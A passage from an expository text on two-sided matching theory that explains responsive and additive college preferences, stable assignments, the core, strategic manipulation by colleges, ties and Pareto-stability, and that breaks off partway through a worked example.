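If a sum of utilities produced these comparisons, we could again add the inequalities. Students 1 and 3 appear once on each side, and students 2, 4 and 5 appear twice on each side. All the terms cancel, so no utilities can produce these comparisons. None of these classes has more than three students, so the example already applies to a college with three seats.

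Independence does not reveal the contradiction here because some students are repeated across classes. In the six-student example, we could use independence to add comparisons by merging classes. Here, merging the classes on the left would produce a class with two copies of students 2, 4 and 5. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) attributes the insufficiency of independence to this kind of overlap, and shows that de Finetti's condition is enough once a rule allows elements to be duplicated.

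In this example, utilities of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 come close to reproducing the college's ranking. They never put two classes in the wrong order, but they make some classes tie where the college strictly prefers one. Edelman and colleagues report that sums of utilities can match every independent ranking of the subsets of five elements at least this closely, but that this fails for some rankings with six elements.

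### The condition that guarantees a sum

Each of these counterexamples contains a list of preferences, at least one of them strict, in which every student appears equally often on both sides, so the students' utilities cancel when the preferences are added up. A group preference satisfies the cancellation condition if it allows no such list. Formally, let A₁, …, Aₖ and B₁, …, Bₖ be any two lists of classes, possibly with repeats, such that each student belongs to as many classes in one list as in the other. If Aᵢ ⊵ Bᵢ for every i, then none of these preferences may be strict.

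An additive preference must satisfy this condition, because the two lists have the same total utility. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that the condition is also sufficient for de Finetti's problem, and Dana Scott later restated the result in linear algebra. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide* explains the reasoning. Each of the college's preferences is a linear inequality whose unknowns are the students' utilities. If no utilities satisfy all the inequalities, then multiplying some of the inequalities by whole numbers and adding them gives a contradiction. Repeating each preference as many times as its multiplier gives two lists that violate the cancellation condition.

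Scott's version applies to a complete preference over any finite collection of sets, so it also covers a college that ranks only classes within its quota. It does not require every student to be acceptable.

Some violations appear only in long lists of preferences. Two preferences are enough in the seminar example, and three in the example with six applicants and two seats. According to Edelman and colleagues, an independent ranking of all subsets never produces a violation with two or three preferences, so the shortest list that can reveal one has four. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) describes the full requirement as an infinite system of conditions, one for each possible list length. For a single college, a computer can instead solve a finite set of inequalities by linear programming and either find suitable utilities or show that there are none.

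Since adding the same students to two classes raises or lowers both totals by the same amount, every additive preference is independent. This gives a chain:

additive ⇒ independent ⇒ responsive

For a college with three seats and five acceptable applicants, some responsive preferences are not independent, and some independent preferences are not additive. With two seats, independent and responsive preferences are the same, but some of them are still not additive.

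## Why a stable assignment exists under every responsive preference

A stable assignment exists whenever colleges have responsive preferences, whether or not a sum of utilities for individual students can represent those preferences. Checking whether an assignment is stable requires only the students' rankings of colleges, the colleges' rankings of individual students, and the quotas. Two markets that agree on all of these therefore have the same stable assignments, even if their colleges compare classes differently. Deferred acceptance uses the same information, so it finds a stable assignment in both.

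Suppose the college with two seats and six applicants, whose preferences led to three contradictory inequalities, instead ranked classes by adding up utilities of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for applicants 1 to 6. It would then prefer {2,6} to {4,5}, reversing its earlier preference. But it would still rank the individual applicants in the same order, so exactly the same assignments would be stable.

### Why responsiveness matters at all

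Stability is defined by how colleges rank individual students, but we still need an assumption about how they rank classes. A blocking pair is supposed to be a student and a college that would both rather be matched, and without such an assumption, a ranking of individuals can be a poor guide to what a college would do. In the earlier case, North ranks Ben above Cora but wants both a mathematician and a historian. If it has Ana and Cora, and Ben would like to come, he and North form a blocking pair by the definition, even though North would rather keep Cora. If it has Ana and Ben, and Cora would like to come, there is no blocking pair, yet North would gladly take Cora in Ben's place.

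Responsiveness rules out both cases, because a college that ranks Ben above Cora then always gains by replacing Cora with Ben. It also justifies the rule that colleges follow in deferred acceptance, which is to keep the highest-ranked acceptable applicants, up to the quota. The resulting class passes the pairing test against every other class the college could choose from the same applicants, so every responsive college likes it best.

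Some authors define blocking pairs through such choices. In Neme and Oviedo's *A decomposition from a substitutable many-to-one matching market* (2024), a worker and a firm block if the worker prefers the firm and the firm would include the worker when choosing freely from its current staff and the worker. For a responsive college whose students are all acceptable, this happens exactly when it ranks the new applicant above one of its students, or has a free seat and finds her acceptable. The two definitions then agree. (Existence also holds under a weaker condition, substitutability, which requires only that a college never drops a chosen student because some other applicant has become unavailable.)

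### Splitting colleges into single seats

The existence of a stable assignment also follows from replacing each college with one-seat copies, a method David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor described in 1983 in a passage that Roth quotes. A college with q seats becomes q one-seat colleges, each with the original college's ranking of individual students, so the market becomes a marriage problem. A student who listed the college now lists its seats in its place, in numerical order.

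In the five-student example, North becomes North 1 and North 2, and South becomes South 1 and South 2. Ana, who prefers North, lists North 1, North 2, South 1 and South 2. Ben, who prefers South, lists South 1, South 2, North 1 and North 2.

Deferred acceptance now takes six rounds instead of three:

1. Ana and Eli apply to North 1, which keeps Ana. Ben, Cora and Dev apply to South 1, which keeps Cora.
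2. Eli applies to North 2, which has no one else. Ben and Dev apply to South 2, which keeps Ben.
3. Dev applies to North 1, which prefers Ana.
4. Dev applies to North 2, which drops Eli for him.
5. Eli applies to South 1, which prefers Cora.
6. Eli applies to South 2, which prefers Ben.

North again ends up with Ana and Dev, South has Cora and Ben, and Eli has no place.

Students don't really care which of a college's seats they have, but the numerical order serves a purpose. The two classes could sit in their seats in four ways, and only one of them is stable. If Dev were in North 1 and Ana in North 2, for example, Ana would prefer North 1 and North 1 would prefer Ana. In a stable seating, each college's best student must have seat 1, the next best seat 2, and so on, with any empty seats at the end. A full class of ten can sit in 3,628,800 ways, but only one has this order. (If the college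 ranks some of its students equally, several seatings may qualify, as Cho (2016) notes in *Two-Sided Matching Theory*.)

An assignment of students to colleges is stable exactly when this seating is stable. Sun, in *Matching and Market Design*, credits the result to Alvin Roth and Marilda Sotomayor.

Suppose the assignment to colleges is stable and a student would rather have some other seat. If that seat is at a different college, she prefers that college to her current match. Because the two do not form a blocking pair, the college must rank her below all its students and, if it has a free seat, must also find her unacceptable. If the seat is at her own college, it has a lower number than hers, and the student in it ranks above her. In both cases, she and the seat cannot block.

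Now suppose the seating is stable, but a student and a college block the assignment to colleges. She prefers the college to her current match, so she prefers each of its seats to her own. The college either ranks her above one of its students or has an empty seat and finds her acceptable. She and that student's seat, or the empty one, would then block the seating, which contradicts its stability.

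Stable assignments and stable seatings therefore correspond one to one. Gale and Shapley proved that every marriage problem has a stable matching, so every college admissions problem has a stable assignment. Other results about stable matchings also carry over. For example, in a marriage problem with strict rankings, the same people stay single in every stable matching. As Sun notes, every stable assignment therefore admits the same students and fills the same number of seats at each college.

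The device gives every seat the same ranking, whoever is in the other seats, and this relies on responsiveness. Neme and Oviedo extend it to substitutable preferences, where the copies of a firm need different rankings. In their example, each of two firms hires at most two workers and is split into six copies. The original market has four stable matchings, but the market of copies has only one under the usual definition of stability, so they have to define stability differently for the copies.

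### What the seats leave out

We can tell from the seats which assignments are stable, but not how a college compares one class with another, as the exchange between North and South showed. This is why Roth's theorem about marriage does not carry over to colleges. Applied to seats, the theorem implies only that no assignment gives every seat a better student than it gets in the stable assignment that is best for the seats. As Sun points out, all the colleges might still prefer some other assignment, because a college can gain as a whole without gaining in every seat.

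In his 2007 survey, Roth explained that the correspondence is between two sets of stable matchings, so it can't be used to compare a stable matching with an unstable one. In a footnote to *Conflict and Coincidence of Interest in Job Matching*, Roth (1985) had similarly remarked that his results about stable outcomes would still hold if each agent could have a fixed number of partners and judged each one separately, but that the resulting model would not be equivalent to one-to-one matching.

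Sun proves that every stable matching in a marriage problem with strict rankings is Pareto-optimal. For seats, this means that no other seating makes some student or seat better off without making another worse off. But an exchange that harms one seat could still be a Pareto improvement for the students and colleges if that seat's college gains enough in another seat. Determining whether this can happen when students' rankings have no ties requires comparing the classes themselves.

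### Coalitions

Blocking pairs are the smallest groups of students and colleges that might upset an assignment. Larger groups might arrange something that no pair could. For example, three colleges and five students could agree to match only among themselves.

A coalition is any group of colleges and students. It can improve on an assignment if its members can rearrange themselves so that:

- its students go only to colleges in the coalition or have no place, and its colleges admit only students in the coalition;
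- no member is worse off than before; and
- at least one member is strictly better off.

The core defined by weak domination is the set of assignments that no coalition can improve on. The domination is "weak" because an improvement may leave some members of the coalition only as well off as before.

With strict rankings and responsive group preferences, this core is exactly the set of stable assignments. Roth stated this in 1985 and called it straightforward to verify, and Roth and Sotomayor repeat it in *The College Admissions Problem Revisited* (1989). Bonifacio and colleagues prove it for a more general model with ties, and their proof becomes shorter when there are no ties.

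Some coalition can improve on any unstable assignment. If a student is at an unacceptable college, she can leave on her own. If a college has an unacceptable student, it can drop that student by forming a coalition with the rest of its class. If a student and a college form a blocking pair, they can form a coalition with the college's current students, leaving out the one she displaces if the college is full. The new student gains, and the classmates who stay are as well off as before. The college's new class differs from its old one by a single swap or addition, so responsiveness guarantees that the college gains too.

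For the other half, suppose an assignment is stable but some coalition can improve on it.

1. At least one college in the coalition gets a different class. This is clear if a college is the member that strictly gains. If a student strictly gains, she must have moved to a new college, since no student in a stable assignment would rather have no place. That college belongs to the coalition, and its class has changed.
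2. Any newcomers to this college also belong to the coalition, so none of them is worse off. Students have no ties, so each newcomer strictly prefers the college to her previous match.
3. The original assignment had no blocking pair. The college must therefore rank every newcomer below every student it had before. If it had a free seat, it must also find every newcomer unacceptable.
4. The college's old class can now be turned into the new one in small steps. Replace departing students with newcomers, one for one, until one of the groups runs out. Each replacement makes the class worse, by the swap condition.
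5. If there are still departing students, remove them. They were all acceptable, so each removal makes the class worse, by the empty-seat condition. If there are still newcomers, the new class is larger than the old one, so the college must have had a free seat. It therefore finds the newcomers unacceptable, and each one it adds makes the class worse.
6. The class has changed, so there was at least one such step. By transitivity, the college strictly prefers its old class. But no member of the coalition was supposed to be worse off, so the coalition cannot exist.

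This half uses responsiveness only in steps 4 and 5, to show that each newcomer's low rank makes the class worse for the college. At every step, the class is no larger than the larger of the old and new classes, so it stays within the quota.

The proof also shows why it doesn't matter which responsive preference the college has. All the newcomers rank below all the students who were there before, so all responsive preferences with the same individual ranking rank the old class higher. The comparisons that responsiveness leaves open never arise. Suppose a two-seat college has its 1st and 4th choices in a stable assignment. Responsiveness doesn't determine whether it prefers {1,4} or {2,3}. But a coalition that included the college could give it the 2nd and 3rd only if both wanted to come, and then either one would already have formed a blocking pair with the college, which ranks both above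 its 4th choice.

The core is therefore the same for every responsive group preference that extends the given rankings of individual students, even though it is defined using colleges' comparisons of whole classes. It is never empty, because a stable assignment always exists. *Quasi-stability notions in two-sided matching models* (2024) contains the same conclusion for many-to-one markets.

### Coalitions in which everyone must gain

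Requiring every member of a coalition to gain strictly would make the core too large, because it would include unstable assignments. Suppose North is the only college and has two seats. Ana, Ben and Cora all want to go there, and North ranks them in that order. If North admits Ana and Cora, the assignment is unstable, because North and Ben would both gain if he took Cora's seat. But no coalition can make all its members strictly better off. Ana and Cora can't gain, because they already have the only place they want. North and Ben can't both gain without them, because North prefers Ana and Cora to Ben alone.

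Under weak domination, Ana can join the coalition because she is no worse off, so North, Ana and Ben can improve on the assignment together. More generally, Cho states that when rankings are strict, every stable assignment belongs to the core in which a blocking coalition must make every member better off, but that this core may also contain other assignments.

Another way to deal with Ana is to let North keep her without asking her to join the coalition. Cho and Sun both give a definition that allows this, called group stability. Every member of a coalition must strictly gain, and its colleges may admit new students only from the coalition, but they can keep any of their current students. North and Ben can then form a coalition by themselves. With responsive preferences, an assignment is group stable exactly when it is stable. Sun stresses that, besides letting us focus on small coalitions,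 this equivalence lets us tell whether any coalition will break up an assignment without knowing how colleges rank whole classes.

### Stable assignments are Pareto-optimal when there are no ties

A Pareto improvement is an improvement by the coalition of all students and colleges. When rankings are strict on both sides, no coalition can improve on a stable assignment, so every stable assignment is Pareto-optimal under every responsive group preference.

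In any Pareto improvement on a stable assignment, each student who moves to a new college must strictly prefer it, since she has no ties in her preferences and cannot end up worse off. Because the original assignment was stable, the new college ranks her below every student it already had, and finds her unacceptable if it had a free seat. A college that replaces its own students with such students, or adds them to its class, is therefore worse off. So is a college that only loses students, since they were all acceptable. No college can therefore gain or lose students in a Pareto improvement, so no such improvement exists.

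A college might accept a loss in one seat for a gain in another, but no Pareto improvement on a stable assignment could involve that exchange, because the college ranks every student who would rather attend it below all the students it already has. When rankings are strict, every stable assignment is therefore Pareto-optimal, and Sotomayor's requirement of Pareto-stability excludes none of them. This follows from the individual rankings alone, whether or not the colleges add up utilities.

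Both sides' rankings have to be strict. If a student is indifferent between two colleges, she can move from one to the other without preferring the new one, and stability then doesn't imply that the new college ranks her below its own students. If a college is indifferent between a newcomer and one of its students, it can replace that student with the newcomer and be no worse off, and the newcomer may gain.

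An assignment can also be Pareto-optimal without being stable. When North admits Ana and Cora and leaves Ben out, there is a blocking pair but no Pareto improvement, since Ben could get a seat only if Ana or Cora lost hers.

Pareto-optimality takes the students' interests into account as well as the colleges'. If only the colleges' interests counted, an unstable assignment could be better than a stable one. In the three-college example that Roth used in 1985, all the colleges prefer an unstable assignment to the best stable one, but it moves three of the four students to colleges they like less.

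## What colleges can and cannot conclude when they compare outcomes

Roth and Sotomayor proved in 1989 that when students and colleges have strict rankings and colleges have responsive preferences, a college cannot get its 1st and 4th choices at one stable assignment and its 2nd and 3rd at another. If it could, two colleges with the same ranking of individual students might disagree about which assignment is better for them. More generally, they proved that if a college gets class A at one stable assignment and class B at another, and A ▷ B, then s ≻ t for every student s in A and every student t who is in B but not in A.

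Roth and Sotomayor proved that if a college gets different classes at two stable assignments, it ranks even the weakest student in the better class above every student who appears only in the other class. So if a college ranks students 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and gets {1,4} at one assignment and {2,3} at another, at least one of the assignments is unstable. If both were stable and the college preferred {1,4}, it would have to rank 4 above 2 and 3. If it preferred {2,3}, it would have to rank 2 and 3 above 1. It couldn't be indifferent either, because they also proved that a college always strictly prefers one of two different classes that it gets at stable assignments.

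The theorem even rules out some pairs of classes that responsiveness can compare. Every responsive college prefers {1,3} to {2,4}, but it can't get {1,3} at one stable assignment and {2,4} at another, because 3 ranks below 2. In a 1985 footnote, Roth wrote that a college that got these two classes at different stable assignments would get {1,2} at its best stable assignment. His inference is correct, but the later theorem shows that the case never occurs.

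Sun gives an example with five colleges, seven students and exactly four stable assignments. One college has three seats, ranks the students from 1 to 7, and gets these classes:

{1,3,4} ▷ {3,4,5} ▷ {3,5,6} ▷ {5,6,7}

All responsive preferences with this individual ranking put the four classes in this order. The same is true in any market with strict rankings. If two colleges rank individual students the same way, they also rank stable assignments the same way, even if one adds up utilities and the other has preferences that no sum can reproduce.

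### Why one seat cannot gain while another loses

The proof again uses the one-seat copies, with each college's students seated in order from best to worst. M and N denote the two stable assignments.

If a seat does better at M than at N, its student at M must do better at N, or the two would block N. If a student does better at N, her seat at N must do better at M, or the two would block M. So M gives each seat that does better at M a different student who does better at N, and N gives each of these students a different one of these seats. The two groups are therefore equally large, so at N, too, every seat that does better at M has a student who does better at N.

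Now suppose a college's seat 1 does better at M than at N, and let t be the student who has that seat at N. She prefers seat 1 to her place at M. If seat 2 did at least as well at N as at M, the college would rank t above whoever has seat 2 at M, because it ranks her above whoever has seat 2 at N. She would also prefer seat 2 to her place at M, because seat 2 comes directly after seat 1 on her list. She and seat 2 would then block M, which is impossible because M is stable. Seat 2 must therefore do better at M as well. The same argument works for any seat and the next one, so if one seat does better at M, all later seats do too.

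This rules out {1,4} and {2,3} directly, because seat 1 would do better with the first class and seat 2 with the second.

To finish the proof, suppose the college prefers its class at M to its class at N. Then every seat whose occupant changes has a higher-ranked student at M than at N, since otherwise responsiveness would make the class at N the better one. Let t be any student who is at the college at N but not at M. Her seat has a higher-ranked student at M, so she prefers this college to her assignment at M. Since M has no blocking pair, the college must rank all its students at M above her.

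The argument about seats also gives a theorem that Sun credits to a 1986 article by Roth. If a college has a free seat at some stable assignment, it gets exactly the same students at every stable assignment. Each college fills the same number of seats at all of them, so this college's last seat is always empty. Its other seats can't change either, because if any of them had different students at two stable assignments, the last seat would have to change too. A hospital that can't fill its posts under one stable procedure would therefore get the same doctors under any other stable procedure.

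### An unstable assignment that every college prefers

Colleges can still agree that an unstable assignment is better than every stable one. Roth showed this in 1985 with three colleges and four students. With names in place of his symbols, the rankings are:

| College | Seats | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev |
| East | 1 | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev |
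| West | 1 | Cora | Ana | Ben | Dev |

| Student | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | West | North | East |
| Ben | East | North | West |
| Cora | North | West | East |
| Dev | North | East | West |

If the students apply, deferred acceptance ends after one round with every student at their first choice. North gets Cora and Dev, East gets Ben, and West gets Ana.

Deferred acceptance can also run with the colleges making offers and each student holding the best offer so far. This produces the stable assignment that is best for the colleges and worst for the students:

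1. North makes offers to Ana and Ben, East to Ana, and West to Cora. Ana rejects East.
2. East turns to Ben, who drops North.
3. North turns to Cora, who drops West.
4. West turns to Ana, who drops North.
5. North turns to Dev, who accepts.

The result is the same as before. The best and worst stable assignments for the students coincide, so there is only one stable assignment, and it gives North its 3rd and 4th choices.

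If North instead gets Ben and Dev, East gets Ana, and West gets Cora, then East and West each have their first choice rather than their second. North has {2,4} rather than {3,4} because Ben replaces Cora, so it is better off under every responsive preference. No college has to weigh a better student against a worse one, so utilities would add nothing to the comparison.

The new assignment is unstable because North prefers both Ana and Cora to Dev, and both students prefer North to their new colleges. All three colleges stay better off only if North turns both students down.

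Roth's theorem about marriage still holds for individual seats, because not every seat gains. North's seat 1 gets Ben instead of Cora, but its seat 2 has Dev in both matchings. In his 2007 survey, Roth explains why the theorem fails for whole colleges by merging two men from a marriage problem into one agent with two positions. One man gains at an unstable matching and the other is unaffected, so the merged agent gains.

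The theorem still holds for students, who each want only one place. No assignment, stable or unstable, is better for every student than the one deferred acceptance produces when students apply.

### How North gains by lying

A stable procedure turns any reported rankings into an assignment that is stable for those rankings. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for a college if no false report gives it a better class, whatever the others report. Roth used the same example to prove that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for every college.

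If everyone reports truthfully, any stable procedure must assign Cora and Dev to North, because no other assignment is stable. Suppose North instead lists only Ben and then Dev, as if Ana and Cora were unacceptable. When students apply, North now rejects Cora, who goes to West and displaces Ana. North rejects Ana too, so she goes to East and displaces Ben, who goes to North. North ends up with Ben and Dev. If the colleges make the offers, they reach the same assignment in one round. Because both methods give the same assignment, it is the only stable one for the reported rankings, and every stable procedure must choose it.

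North gains because it swaps Cora for Ben. It would gain under every responsive preference with its ranking, so assuming that colleges add up utilities would not remove the incentive to lie. Asking colleges for their full group preferences would not help either, since Roth notes that the result is the same if they report those.

North could do better still with a smaller lie. If it strikes out only Cora, she again goes to West and displaces Ana, but Ana's next choice is North, which now accepts her. North gets Ana and Dev, its 1st and 4th choices. This is again the only stable assignment for the reported rankings. (It wouldn't have served for Roth's other result, because East has Ben both before and after and so gains nothing.)

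North has to know a lot about the other rankings to plan either lie. Roth's theorem shows that such opportunities exist, but not how often a real college could find one.

### Why a student cannot do the same

When students apply, deferred acceptance is strategyproof for them, meaning that no student can gain by misreporting her preferences. Roth derived this property from the marriage problem. Splitting colleges into seats leaves each student as a single agent with the same preferences, so what holds for students in the market of seats also holds in the original market. Domaniç and colleagues later obtained the same property for markets with ties.

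Sun gives a short proof for the marriage problem, which carries over to students as follows. Suppose a student gets into some college by submitting a false list. If the college is unacceptable to her, she gains nothing by lying. If it is acceptable:

1. Suppose she had listed only this college. The assignment she got by lying would still be stable, since she has her only listed choice. Every stable assignment admits the same students, so every stable assignment for this one-college list admits her.
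2. Suppose instead she submits her true list, cut off just below this college. If some stable assignment left her out, it would also be stable for the one-college list, because a shorter list can't create new blocking pairs for her. That contradicts step 1. So she gets this college or one she likes better.
3. Restoring the rest of her true list changes nothing, because deferred acceptance never gets that far down it. Telling the truth therefore gives her a college at least as good as the one she got by lying.

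The corresponding result for colleges holds only when each has one seat. When one-seat colleges make the offers, none of them can gain by lying, and Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved that no group of them can lie in a way that makes every member strictly better off. A college with two seats is like a group of two that submits a joint report. When North lies, it fills one seat with a student it prefers and does no better or worse with the other, which their theorem allows.

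Letting colleges make the offers therefore doesn't protect them from having to consider false reports, and it takes away the students' protection as well.

### Understating the quota

A college can also report fewer seats than it has. Sönmez proved in *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets* (1997) that no stable procedure always prevents colleges from gaining this way. Whether a college gains can depend on how it compares classes that responsiveness alone does not rank.

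His proof, as Sun presents it, needs only two colleges and three students. North ranks Ana, Ben and Cora in that order, and South ranks them in reverse. Ana prefers South; Ben and Cora prefer North. The stable assignments depend on the reported quotas:

| North's quota | South's quota | Stable assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | North: Ben, Cora; South: Ana |
| 2 | 1 | North: Ben, Cora; South: Ana<br>or North: Ana, Ben; South: Cora |
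| 1 | 1 | North: Ana; South: Cora; Ben has no place |

With quotas of 2 for North and 1 for South, a stable procedure has to choose between two assignments. If it gives North Ben and Cora, and North prefers Ana alone to that pair, then North gains by reporting one seat when these are the true quotas. If it gives North Ana and Ben, then South gains by reporting one seat when both colleges really have two, because it gets Cora in place of Ana. Either way, some college has a reason to understate its quota.

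South's gain follows from its ranking of individual students, but North's gain depends on {1} ▷ {2,3}, which responsiveness does not determine. If North prefers Ben and Cora instead, it has no reason to hide a seat.

Suppose every hospital prefers a larger group of acceptable interns to a smaller one, whoever is in them. Konishi and Ünver (2006) prove in *Games of capacity manipulation in hospital-intern markets* that a hospital then never gains by understating its quota under deferred acceptance with interns applying. Say a hospital hires k interns when it reports truthfully. If it reports fewer than k seats, it gets fewer interns, which it likes less. If it hides only empty seats, the truthful assignment is still stable. Since this procedure gives hospitals their worst stable assignment, the hospital does no better than by reporting truthfully.

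The argument about empty seats holds for every responsive preference, however the college weighs class size against quality. Ehlers (2010), in *Manipulation via capacities revisited*, distinguishes two ways to understate capacity: a college with vacancies may drop empty seats, and a full college may drop filled ones. When students apply, a college can gain only by dropping filled seats, and only if it prefers a smaller class with better students.

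When colleges make the offers, a college can benefit from hiding an empty seat, even if colleges always prefer larger classes. Suppose North has two seats and prefers Ben to Ana, while South has one seat and prefers Ana to Ben. Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South. If North reports both seats, it makes offers to both students. Ana rejects South's offer, so South makes one to Ben, who leaves North to accept it. North ends up with Ana and an empty seat. If North reports only one seat, it makes an offer only to Ben. Ana then accepts South's offer, and North keeps Ben, whom it prefers to Ana.

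According to Konishi and Ünver, the American clearinghouse for medical interns moved in 1998 from a procedure based on hospitals' offers to one based on interns' applications. They also prove that under both procedures, a hospital that understates its quota never harms another hospital and never helps an intern. In the example with three students, suppose North has two seats, South has one, and the procedure is based on students' applications. If North reports only one seat, South gets Cora instead of Ana, Ana and Cora each move to a college they like less, and Ben loses his place.

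If everyone is acceptable to everyone else, and either all hospitals rank the interns identically or all interns rank the hospitals identically, there is only one stable assignment for any reported quotas. Konishi and Ünver show this, and also that a hospital with responsive preferences then never gains by hiding seats, even if it prefers one outstanding intern to two good ones.

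## Ties, and Pareto-stability when only individual rankings are known

When all rankings are strict, every stable assignment is Pareto-optimal and therefore Pareto-stable. With ties, a stable assignment may not be Pareto-optimal, and ties are common. A Scottish clearinghouse that matches about 750 student doctors with 50 training programmes each year lets hospitals report ties. According to Erdil and Ergin, most hospitals do so, and some sort all the doctors into three groups. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore requires its students to rank courses strictly, but 76% of the roughly 1,200 students surveyed in Chen and Li's *Ties Matter* (2013) were indifferent between two or more of the courses they wanted.

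### What tie-breaking can waste

A college with one seat left and two applicants it ranks equally has to hold one and reject the other, so deferred acceptance works only after someone has broken the ties. The result is still stable for the true rankings, because breaking a tie never reverses a strict preference, and so any pair that blocks under the true rankings also blocks under the tie-broken ones. A stable assignment therefore exists even when there are ties.

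But tie-breaking can also add blocking pairs. In Erdil and Ergin's example with two firms, worker i is indifferent between firms A and B, and A is indifferent between workers i and j, while j prefers A and B prefers i. If everyone breaks ties alphabetically, i and A rank each other first, so the only stable assignment puts i at A and j at B. Swapping the workers would help j and B without hurting i or A, and the resulting assignment is also stable for the true rankings. Alphabetical tie-breaking rules it out by making i and A a blocking pair, even though both are indifferent. Reverse alphabetical order would have produced the better assignment.

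The waste can affect every worker in a market. Suppose ten firms, with one position each, are indifferent between ten workers, and no two workers share a favourite or a least favourite firm. Giving every worker her least favourite firm is stable, because no firm would strictly gain from a change. Deferred acceptance produces this assignment if the firms make the offers and each breaks its ties in favour of the worker who ranks it last. Yet every worker could move up nine places to her favourite firm without making any firm worse off.

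### A requirement between two others

One remedy would be to let a pair block an assignment when one of them strictly gains and the other loses nothing. An assignment with no unacceptable matches and no such pair is called strongly stable. Strong stability rules out the wasteful assignment in the two-firm example, because j would gain by joining A and A would be no worse off. But a strongly stable assignment may not exist. If two students want a college's only seat and the college ranks them equally, whichever student goes without it would block the assignment together with the college.

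Sotomayor looked for a less demanding condition. In one of her examples, eight boys share four rooms, and no two boys would both gain by moving in together. But boys 3, 5 and 7 could trade roommates among themselves so that each gets someone he prefers. The roommates are indifferent, so nobody loses, and Sotomayor expects the trade to happen. After it, boy 3 would rather room with boy 2 than with his new roommate, and boy 2 would not mind. But Sotomayor does not count their moving in together as an acceptable exchange, because it would hurt their current roommates, who would be left with no one.

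Pareto-stability therefore assumes that indifferent people will accept a harmless trade but won't leave a partner for someone they like no better. It also assumes that someone can organise the trade. In this example, six boys must move at once, which a clearinghouse can arrange more easily than the boys can.

Every strongly stable assignment meets Sotomayor's requirement of Pareto-stability, and every Pareto-stable assignment is stable. In the example with eight boys, no assignment is strongly stable, but at least two are Pareto-stable.

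She proved this for markets in which everyone has one partner. For colleges with several seats, it follows from a theorem about coalitions by Bonifacio and colleagues. They assume that each college has a complete responsive group preference, possibly with ties, and compare three kinds of core with three kinds of stability:

| A coalition can upset an assignment if | Assignments that no coalition can upset |
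|---|---|
| every member strictly gains | all the stable ones, and sometimes others |
| no member loses and at least one strictly gains | exactly the strongly stable ones |
| no member loses and at least one has a different match | exactly the "super stable" ones |

(An assignment is super stable if no student and college outside it would even be indifferent to matching with each other.)

The middle row describes the core that coincides with the stable assignments when rankings are strict. With ties, this core can be smaller than the set of stable assignments, and even empty. A strongly stable assignment has no Pareto improvement, because the group of all students and colleges is itself a coalition. Strong stability depends only on individual rankings, and the theorem holds for every complete responsive preference, including those that come from sums. A strongly stable assignment is therefore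 Pareto-stable whichever of these preferences the colleges have. Whether other stable assignments are Pareto-stable can depend on group preferences.

### Why an improvement stays stable

Erdil and Ergin wanted to find Pareto-stable assignments using only colleges' rankings of individual students. They therefore used the minimal responsive extension, under which a college likes a new class at least as well as its old one only if the two classes pass the pairing test, meaning that each entry in the new class is at least as good as its partner in the old one. They assumed that no student is indifferent between a college and having no place, just as they assumed that no college is indifferent between a student and an empty seat.

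They first prove a lemma. If M is a stable assignment, and every student and every college likes the assignment N at least as well as M, then N is also stable.

1. N contains no unacceptable match. Each student likes her place at N at least as well as her place at M, which was acceptable or no place at all. Each entry in a college's class at N is at least as good as its partner at M, which was an acceptable student or an empty seat.
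2. Suppose a student s and a college c block N. Then s prefers c to her place at N, so she also prefers it to her place at M.
3. The college ranks s above some entry x of its class at N, which may be a student or an empty seat. In the pairing, x has a partner y in the college's class at M, and x ≽ y. So the college ranks s above y too.
4. Therefore s and c block M. This is impossible, because M is stable.

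Step 3 relies on the pairing, which guarantees that if s could displace someone at N, she could already have displaced someone at M. If a college compared classes by total utility instead, it might accept a much worse student in one seat in exchange for a much better one in another, and this step would fail.

A Pareto-stable assignment always exists. Breaking the ties and running deferred acceptance gives a stable assignment. By the lemma, any Pareto improvement on it is also stable, as is any further improvement. Each improvement leaves everyone at least as well off and someone better off, so no assignment can repeat. Since there are finitely many assignments, repeated improvement must end at a stable assignment that allows no further Pareto improvement.

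### Cycles and chains

This argument gives no method for finding an improvement. Comparing an assignment with every other one would take far too long, because the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the size of the market. Erdil and Ergin showed that it is enough to look for two simple kinds of exchange.

An improvement cycle is a ring of two or more admitted students in which each takes the next student's seat. Each student must like her new college at least as well as her old one, and the new college must rank her at least as high as the student she replaces. At least one of these preferences must be strict.

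An improvement chain starts with a student who has no place and ends at a free seat. Each student takes over the next one's seat on the same terms. The last student moves into the free seat, at a college that finds her acceptable and that she likes at least as well as her old one. A chain always makes somebody better off, because the first student gets a place and the last college gets an extra student.

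If the assignment is stable, every move in a cycle or chain involves a tie. Otherwise the student and her new college would both strictly gain, so they would be a blocking pair. In a chain, for example, the last student must be indifferent between her old college and the one with the free seat.

Erdil and Ergin proved that a stable assignment is Pareto-optimal under the minimal responsive extension exactly when it has no improvement cycle and no improvement chain. Carrying out either one is a Pareto improvement, so a Pareto-optimal assignment has neither. For the other direction, suppose that N is a Pareto improvement on a stable assignment M. We pair the entries of each college's two classes as in the lemma, so that each student who stays at the college is her own partner. We then draw an arrow from each moving student to her partner, the student whose seat she takes.

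If N admits no new student, every college has as many students as before. Each student who moves then has one outgoing and one incoming arrow, so the arrows form cycles. Somebody strictly gains, so at least one of these cycles contains a strict preference and is therefore an improvement cycle.

If N gives a place to a student who had none at M, the arrows from her form a path. She must have taken over someone's seat, because if her new college had had a free seat, she and the college would have blocked M. No arrow leads to her, since she had no seat to take over, and no two arrows lead to the same student. The path therefore can't loop and must end with a student who moves into an empty seat, which makes it an improvement chain.

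The search for cycles and chains compares only individual students, individual colleges and empty seats, not whole classes. A computer can draw every possible arrow and find closed loops with a standard network algorithm. Erdil and Ergin proved that their whole procedure's running time grows at most in proportion to the number of seats times the cube of the number of students. They also cite simulations by Diebold and Bichler in which the procedure improved the average rank of workers' matches by about 10%, even though it makes only changes that leave the firms no worse off.

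### A run with two seats at each college

North and South have two seats each, and four students apply:

| College | Ranking |
|---|---|
| North | Ana, then Ben, Cora and Dev tied |
| South | Ana, Ben, Cora, Dev |

| Student | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | North, South |
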